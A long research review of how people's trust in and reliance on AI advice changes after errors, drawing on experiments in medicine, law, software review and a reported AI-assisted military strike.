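Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), found that trust in an automated aid can fall even as the aid becomes more reliable. This suggests that trust does not simply rise after each success and fall after each failure. Participants used the aid to identify the dominant colour in 300 trials. When its reliability fell from 100% to 50%, trust started high and then declined. Trust also declined in another group, for whom reliability rose from 50% to 100%. In a second experiment, reliability rose from 70% to 100%, and trust increased.

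Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to regain after people have used an unreliable system. One possible reason is that people judge a system by its whole record. An aid whose reliability rose steadily from 50% to 100% was almost perfect by the end but had been right on only 75% of all trials, compared with 85% for an aid that rose from 70% to 100%. Averaging makes sense if a system stays the same, but it makes people slow to notice when one has improved, which is common because software companies update their products often.

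Habit may also affect how much people rely on advice. In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024) had people play rock-paper-scissors in sets of 50 rounds, with an algorithm that suggested moves. After each round, players could see how they would have done if they had made the opposite decision about the advice. Those who saw the algorithm fail early used it too little later on, while those who saw it succeed early relied on it more. Rejecting advice made players more likely to reject it again, whereas the effect of accepting it depended on how the round turned out.

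Even players who ignored the algorithm kept seeing its suggestions. Outside the laboratory, someone disappointed with a program can close it and never see its later successes. A brief loss of trust could then permanently reduce reliance, and an experiment that makes everyone stay to the end would not show this effect.

### Early and late errors

These results suggest that early errors do the most damage, and research on legal decisions partly supports this. In an experiment reported in *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2023), people estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI of either high or low accuracy. People trusted the accurate AI more. Their ratings of it rose over the session, and their reliance on it did not decline.

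The team then studied single errors in *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 208 people evaluated 14 legal cases before and after seeing an AI's advice, which was occasionally wrong either early or late in the series. Trust ratings fell significantly after both early and late errors, but quickly recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and also recovered. The researchers suggest that a run of good advice makes people more tolerant of a later mistake, as we would expect from the doctor's calculation.

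Researchers disagree about whether early or late errors lower trust more. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, an undated project page, reports that early errors do, even if the AI is accurate afterwards. But in a student experiment that the Berlin University Alliance published in 2025, people rated an AI as more trustworthy after an early error than after a late one, though the weight they gave its advice did not clearly differ. Freel and colleagues also found that a severe error lowered trust most when it came last.

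Much of the conflict could come from when trust is measured. Suppose an error always lowers trust by 20 points, and each correct answer afterwards removes half of the remaining loss. One user sees the AI's only error in the third of 14 cases, and another sees it in the last. If trust is measured after the last case, the first user's trust has almost fully recovered, while the second user's is still 20 points lower.

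| When researchers measure trust | Loss from early error | Loss from late error |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the error | 20 points | 20 points |
| Once, after the last case | Almost 0 | 20 points |
| After every case, then averaged | 2.9 points | 1.4 points |

If two users react identically to an error, but one sees it early in the session and the other late, a questionnaire at the end makes the late error look far worse, while an average over the session makes the early one look twice as bad. Freel and colleagues used a questionnaire at the end, which favours their result. It also matters whether a study measures trust through ratings or behaviour, since Kahr's team and the Berlin students each found that timing affected one but not the other.

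A company that wants repeat customers may care most about the rating at the end of a session. A hospital should care more about each decision, because a patient whose doctor ignored good advice in the fourth case is not helped when the doctor trusts the advice again in the fourteenth.

### When an AI corrects an expert

If failures affect trust more than successes do, an AI that catches a human expert's mistake may reduce trust in the expert without raising trust in the AI much. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, tested this with 157 people who played students planning their courses with a human advisor. In three of the six groups, the advisor overlooked an invalid course, then learned of the mistake from a rule book, from an AI the advisor had asked to check, or from an automatic AI warning. Every student ended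 up with a valid schedule.

The error reduced every rating of the advisor, with effect sizes (eta squared) from 0.04 for benevolence to 0.15 for willingness to use the advisor again. On a scale from 1 to 100, average trust in an advisor without AI was 85 when there was no error and 64 when there was one. The table shows how likely people said they were to use the advisor again, on a scale from 1 to 7.

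| How the advisor's work was checked | No error | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Rule book | 6.36 | 4.39 |
| AI, at the advisor's request | 6.10 | 4.89 |
| AI, automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 |

The fall was smallest with automatic checks, but the differences between the three falls were not statistically significant. Ratings of the AI were not significantly higher when it had caught an error than when there was no error to catch.

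Kim and colleagues suggest that people hold the human they deal with responsible. Another explanation is that students expected a computer to know the course rules, so they learned little from its success. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, one correct recommendation raised trust by at most two points out of 100 on average. A study with 109 people in the groups with AI was unlikely to detect such a small gain. The AI was also always right, so the experiment didn't test what happens to trust in an AI that sometimes corrects the advisor wrongly.

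In September 2026, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues repeated the study in a higher-stakes setting. They showed 166 people a video in which a technician scanned a patient's leg for a blood clot, and asked them to imagine being the patient. In half of the groups, the technician made two errors and corrected both before finishing a satisfactory scan. The researchers then combined the results with those from the course-planning study, for a total of 323 people.

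Expert errors lowered all eight ratings shared by the two studies, and the size of the fall did not differ significantly between medicine and course planning on any of them. The difference came closest to significance for general trust (*p* = 0.08, partial eta squared = 0.01). Ratings of the AI again did not change significantly. If higher stakes made people much less forgiving, the fall should have been clearly larger in medicine. But a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the falls were equal, and the settings differed in more than their stakes. The medical participants, none of whom had a clot, watched a video instead of taking part in a conversation.

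The form of supervision mattered in medicine. People rated the technician's expertise at 5.7 out of 7 when an AI monitored the scan automatically, 5.0 when the technician asked for an AI check, and 4.6 when there was no AI. Ratings in course planning showed no such pattern. A few participants commented that asking the AI looked like uncertainty, while others thought it was conscientious.

Participants in both studies judged human experts whose mistakes did no lasting harm because someone always corrected them. Their trust in the experts still fell substantially. This result fits better with the view that correctness matters most than with the view that people react mainly to the harm an error does.

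### Apologies and explanations

In *Who's Sorry Now*, 162 people read exchanges in which a chatbot made a mistake, and chose between two apologies. They generally preferred an explanation of what had gone wrong to a bare "I'm sorry". After a biased answer, they favoured an apology that acknowledged the hurt the answer might have caused. They had no clear preference after an invented citation. Because every apology came with the same successful correction, and nobody had to take the chatbot's advice afterwards, the experiment doesn't show whether any apology restores trust.

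There is little evidence that an apology changes what people do. OwnYourAI reports, in a second-hand summary of two experiments, that a simple apology from an AI did not significantly repair people's confidence in its advice or the weight they gave it. In the 2022 hiring experiment, the shortlists became fair at the same time as the apology, so we can't tell what effect the apology had.

An explanation can help restore trust if it gives people a reason to expect the AI to do better. In Kox and colleagues' scouting game, trust recovered much more when the AI blamed a weak sensor than when it admitted a deliberate choice, because the admission showed people that its motive was worse than they had assumed.

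Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025), in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, compared three other remedies: a confidence score, an explanation of what the system could do, and a chance to give feedback. Each of the 68 participants received one remedy and saw a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error in the third answer. Trust dropped immediately after the error, then recovered at about the same rate with all three remedies. The study had no group without a remedy, so it can't show whether any of them was better than nothing.

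Trust recovered logarithmically, quickly at first and then more slowly. On such a curve, trust rises as much between the first and second correct answers as between the eighth and sixteenth. In their comments, participants expressed lasting distrust despite the model's later accuracy, and Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may permanently damage trust. The evidence for this is limited, because the study covered only 17 answers after the error and trust was still rising during them.

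### Renewed good performance

Good advice seems to repair trust more dependably than words do. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity*, asked 280 people to search X-ray images of baggage for weapons and tools, with an AI's help. The AI was right about the first 12 bags, wrong about the next three and right about the last 24. The three errors were easy to see. Participants earned $0.15 for each correct decision and learned what was in a bag only if they opened it, which took ten seconds.

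Participants' agreement with the AI collapsed during its three errors, then returned to about its earlier level. The collapse is weak evidence of lost trust, because people who can see that an answer is wrong will reject it however much they trust its source. The recovery is more informative, as it shows that three obvious mistakes in a row did not make people reject the good advice that followed. Most of their trust ratings were higher at the end of the session than before it. This increase may have been reasonable, since the AI was right about 36 of the 39 bags (92%) and the researchers had told participants it was about 85% accurate.

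Participants who had seen the AI miss forbidden objects agreed with it slightly more afterwards than those who had seen it raise false alarms (their odds of agreeing were about 1.2 times as high). The severity view predicts the opposite, because a miss is more serious at an airport. However, many of the people who saw false alarms also saw pictures explaining the AI's mistaken reasoning, while misses came with only a line of text, so the explanations may have caused the difference.

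Pictures that highlighted the part of the image the AI had used helped people reject the wrong advice. They reduced the odds of agreeing with an error by about 70% compared with pictures of similar objects. Explanations are probably better used this way than to persuade people to trust the AI again.

Yang and colleagues' experiment took about half an hour, and the baggage task took 29 minutes on average. A recovery of trust in such a short session can't show whether a doctor will remember a dangerous error a month later. The University of Zurich's *Patricia Kahr receives her Doctorate!* describes a thesis that adds fieldwork to the laboratory studies and suggests that early experiences may anchor people's behaviour.

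### Severity and deserved trust

The scouting game suggests that trust repair depends on what people think a violation reveals. There is weaker evidence that greater harm slows repair. Freel and colleagues found that trust was still lower 13 correct images after a severe error, but only in ratings. The baggage experiment measured behaviour and, if anything, found the opposite. To settle the question, researchers would need to track reliance after harmful and harmless errors of the same kind.

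Whether restored trust is deserved depends on how reliable the system is. Martell and colleagues' language model got 19 of its 20 answers right. If its one error made people think it was right only half the time, an apology that raised their estimate back to 95% would improve their calibration. The same apology from a model that was right 60% of the time would leave them trusting it far too much. In Rittenberg and colleagues' experiment, people who still distrusted the aid after it had become almost perfect made the opposite mistake.

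A return to high agreement can hide overreliance. The AI in the baggage experiment made no errors after the first three, so a participant who accepted all its advice again would look the same as one who checked each bag and found the AI right. Researchers could tell them apart by adding another error once trust had recovered, much as Jones and colleagues followed four correct answers with a wrong one.

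## Evidence from medicine, law, software and war

In the baggage experiment, a participant who wrongly trusted the AI lost fifteen cents. A doctor who makes that mistake can harm a patient, and a lawyer can lose the right to practise. To compare such cases with laboratory experiments, we need to know how reliable the system was, what was at stake, how soon users learned of errors, and what they did with the advice. Records of real work seldom include all four details, and the trials that come closest mostly use invented patients.

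### Trials with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's diagnoses, but the researchers had planted errors in three of the six diagnoses offered to half of the physicians. Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points.

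That average understates the effect of a wrong answer, because only half of the cases contained one. If the groups did equally well on the other three cases, the planted errors lowered scores on the cases that contained them by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If its errors had no effect on those who didn't, they lowered those scores by about 40 points among participants who did. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

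In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 259 clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. With inaccurate AI advice, they were right about 50% of the time, significantly less often than when they worked alone. When the system withheld low-confidence advice, their accuracy rose to about 55%, but they became more likely to undertreat patients who needed help. Perhaps they took the missing advice as a sign that nothing was wrong.

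Telling physicians which answers to doubt may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports on 72 AI-trained physicians who received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with serious errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each answer, based on ratings by three language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The stakes were the same for both groups, so the information about correctness probably made the difference, although a red light may just have made physicians read more carefully.

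Intensive-care physicians resisted wrong advice much more successfully in Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. The 38 physicians worked in a mock ward with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they chose drug doses before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. Two of the six recommendations were dangerous. Physicians said they would stop 83% of the dangerous recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. In 92% of the dangerous cases, they either said they would stop the recommendation or asked for a senior colleague's opinion.

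The visibility of the errors may explain most of the difference from the Pakistani trial. The dangerous doses were extreme, which made them easier to spot than a plausible but wrong diagnosis in fluent prose. The physicians had also already settled on their own doses, were under no time pressure, and had been told that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively. Doctors' care when a life seems to depend on it could also have played a part.

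### Experience

Experienced doctors can usually spot more errors than less experienced ones. The largest effects come from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

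*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology residents on written descriptions of breast scans. The AI's estimate of cancer risk was wrong about half the time. The table shows how often readers in the two studies were right.

| Readers | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch: inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
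| Dratsch: moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Dratsch: very experienced | 82% | 46% |
| Atman: residents in years 1–3 | 77% | 45% |
| Atman: residents in years 4–5 | 91% | 89% |

Surprisingly, the senior residents did better against wrong advice than Dratsch's very experienced radiologists. People soon see that an AI is unreliable if it is wrong half the time, but they have reason to relax after ten correct suggestions in a row. The residents also read descriptions written by someone else, so they didn't have to find anything in an image. Each group had only ten residents.

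Atman and colleagues also compared cancers with harmless lumps. A missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary biopsy, but residents were no less likely to follow wrong advice about cancers than about harmless lumps. When the AI was wrong, junior residents chose the right management in 48% of both kinds of case. This is only weak evidence against the view that risk matters most, because the residents didn't know beforehand which cases were cancers. When an AI wrongly calls a cancer harmless, it also makes the stakes look low.

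Experience does not always help people judge AI advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (October 2026), when an AI disagreed with a clinician's first diagnosis, professors accepted the AI's answer 66% of the time, senior residents 84% and junior residents 80%. The professors rejected it too often. When they did, their final diagnosis was right only 42% of the time, whereas 96% of the diagnoses that clinicians accepted from the AI were correct. *AISIM* (May 2025) found no significant effect of experience on how often doctors' diagnoses matched an AI's wrong suggestions.

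The form of the advice mattered a great deal in Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. The 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases, most of them with help from GPT-4. They agreed with its wrong diagnoses about 25 to 31% of the time when it gave a bare answer or reasoned step by step, but 63 to 80% when it listed five possibilities and put the wrong one first. GPT-4 also got different cases wrong in different formats, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair.

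Agreement with a wrong answer can also be a coincidence. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 120 diagnoses while an AI displayed a wrong answer, and 93 of their final diagnoses matched it. In 81 of those 93 cases they had also been wrong without the AI, so it seems to have turned a right answer into a wrong one only 12 times. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found the same problem with 13 family physicians, who gave the AI's wrong diagnosis 56% of the time when they could see it and 39% when they couldn't. That difference could be due to chance. One of the researchers works for the tool's maker.

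### Learning from patients' outcomes

Doctors often learn what happened to their patients, which should help them notice bad advice. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 105 physicians, who treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as not very sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians saw each result immediately.

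The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. Those who considered the AI more reliable didn't follow its labels more closely, so here, too, attitudes predicted behaviour poorly.

Part of the reason may be that the physicians' own decisions made the labels look accurate. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover but only 14 of the others, because fewer of them got the drug. Physicians saw each result immediately, but no single result showed that a label was wrong. They could discover the mistake only by comparing the treated patients in the two groups.

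That can't be the whole explanation. In a second experiment with 118 physicians, 70% of patients in both groups recovered, with or without the drug. Physicians still gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated the useless drug at 68 and 47 out of 100 for the two groups. Vinas and colleagues point out that deferring to an official classification can be sensible when a disease is unfamiliar. Still, the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which participants learned the right answer after each conversation, probably make feedback look more powerful than it is in a clinic.

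### Severe warnings in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence from live care concerns good advice that clinicians didn't follow. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), studied 103 clinical officers, who train for a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. About half had an AI that read their notes during the visit and showed a red alert when it found a serious problem. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate. The officers followed 20% of them fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all.

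The officers were treating real patients and the AI was usually right, yet their most common failure was to ignore part of what it recommended. They would seldom have seen the consequences, because treatment failed within 14 days in only about 2% of all patients. The failure rate did not differ significantly between officers with and without the AI.

An earlier rollout of the same tool suggests that much of the problem was practical. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study that OpenAI funded and helped to analyse, 35 to 40% of visits at first ended with a red alert unresolved, only slightly less than the share among colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. Some alerts arrived too late because the software was slow, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. After the clinics fixed the software, coached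 staff to write notes during the visit, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers, the share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to about 20%.

The coaches also presented real cases where an alert had improved a patient's care, which is a kind of feedback about correctness. The study can't separate the effect of this feedback from that of faster software.

### Invented cases in court

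A lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for its contents, and both the opposing side and the judge can look up every case it cites. The lawyer therefore has a lot at stake, and checking that a case exists takes minutes. If high stakes reliably made people check AI advice, invented cases should almost never reach a court.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions in which a party relied on content that AI had made up. By 10 October 2026 it included 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date, so the number per day has more than doubled since 2025. Lawyers account for about four in ten of the American cases. Most of the rest presumably involve people representing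 themselves, who have more trouble checking what AI tells them.

Cronkite News (2025) reports that 12 of the 19 cases cited in one Arizona appeal were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". Three nonexistent cases had case numbers and the initials of real judges. An Alabama court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 and recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.

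The checking rule shows that filing a brief without checking the AI's citations is a poor gamble. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which specialised legal research tools produced false information 17 to 33% of the time. Suppose a brief has a 17% chance of containing an invented case, and only one such brief in 20 leads to a $55,000 penalty. Checking then saves 0.17 × 0.05 × $55,000, or about $470 on average, which would pay for an hour or more of many lawyers' time. This estimate leaves out any harm to the client.

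Lawyers who don't check the cases AI cites may believe the chance of an error is close to zero. This explanation was plausible in June 2023, when a New York court sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* over cases invented by ChatGPT, but it is less plausible now. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Some lawyers may know that AI invents cases but find the ones in front of them too convincing to doubt.

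The database can't show how common such carelessness is, because it leaves out lawyers who catch an invented case and delete it before filing. Suppose AI gives invented cases to 1,000 lawyers, 950 of them notice, and courts catch half of the remaining 50. The database would gain 25 entries, the same number as if AI had given invented cases to only 50 lawyers and none of them had checked. The rising count may also reflect wider use of AI and more suspicious judges. The records show that high stakes don't make everyone check, but stakes could still have a large effect.

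### Who reviews AI-written code

Programmers leave better records. On GitHub, a site for sharing code, developers propose changes to a program through pull requests, which others can review before merging. Tests may expose a bug within minutes, but a security flaw can go unnoticed for years.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of pull requests written with AI agents and 91.0% of those written by people. Most rejections had to do with the project, such as when another developer had already made the change. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), the average acceptance rate was 83% for OpenAI's Codex and 45% for GitHub's Copilot. Codex's rate was highest for documentation, at 92%. This fits the view that risk matters most, since a mistake in documentation seldom breaks a program, but documentation is probably also easier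 to get right.

A high acceptance rate for AI-written code doesn't show that anyone checked it closely. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined AI-written changes to the files that control how a program is assembled. Developers merged most of the changes with few edits, although some contained passwords in plain text or insecure web addresses. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-written pull requests received no review, and that AI agents wrote most of the reviews that did take place. In the same projects, people were more likely to give direct feedback on code written by other people.

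*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that developers trust AI too much to check it. In open-source projects for AI research and development, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with detectable use. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors probably caused it.

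By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for code with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other code. Trust in AI can't easily explain the decline in comments on code written by people. Reviewers may have had more code to read. But AI may also have written much of the code in which its use wasn't detected.

Habit may also affect acceptance. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had accepted a larger share of earlier ones, though those developers may simply have received better suggestions. Basic findings also depend on which projects researchers include. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies of the same collection of pull requests have reached opposite conclusions about acceptance and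 reviewers' effort.

### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The same article relays a Bloomberg report that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, had recommended the site as a target.

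*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed the strike on flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan's headline overstates AI's role, since it was only one of the causes they named. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) also mentions ignored warnings. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

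No official finding settles the matter. Members of Congress demanded the results of the Pentagon's probe in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, but his opinion leaves open how carefully anyone checked the target.

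The public doesn't know how often Maven's recommendations are right, or what its users thought of them. The stakes were very high, and the error was proved only after people had died. But the case isn't clear evidence of misplaced trust in AI, because software that reads an outdated record correctly will still recommend the wrong target, and an officer who checks the recommendation against the same record will agree with it. Under the checking rule, such a check has almost no chance of catching the error. Somebody might have noticed it in a recent photograph, if they had the time to look for one.

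### Time pressure and workload

Dangerous jobs are often busy ones, so field studies can mistake the effect of workload for an effect of risk. Suppose an AI system is right 92% of the time. In a quiet clinic, an error does 100 units of harm and a check takes time worth 2 units. Checking prevents 8 units of harm on average, so the doctor checks. In a crowded emergency department, an error does 200 units of harm, but a check takes time worth 20 units because other patients are waiting. Checking prevents only 16 units of harm on average, so the same doctor skips it. An observer comparing the two would find less checking where the risk was higher, and might conclude that risk makes people careless or that emergency doctors trust AI more.

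The same problem affects the cases above. In the Minab case, the stakes were extreme, staff had been cut and, in Erfan's summary, an AI did work that used to take analysts hours. Kenyan clinical officers had a median of 11 minutes per patient. A lawyer who files an invented case may have been overconfident or facing a deadline that night, and the court record often won't show which.

Lack of time can't fully explain the harm from wrong advice. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and still did much worse when the advice was wrong. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the countdown increased the AI's influence but did not make people more likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one. Time pressure did appear to make the consequences of wrong advice worse, since performance fell as people relied more on the AI. More experienced staff relied on it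 less.

However, a ten-second countdown does not simulate the end of a night shift well. To separate the effects of workload and risk, a hospital could randomly vary how many cases each doctor receives, keep the mix of patients the same, and record how often doctors check the AI's advice on the most and least dangerous cases.
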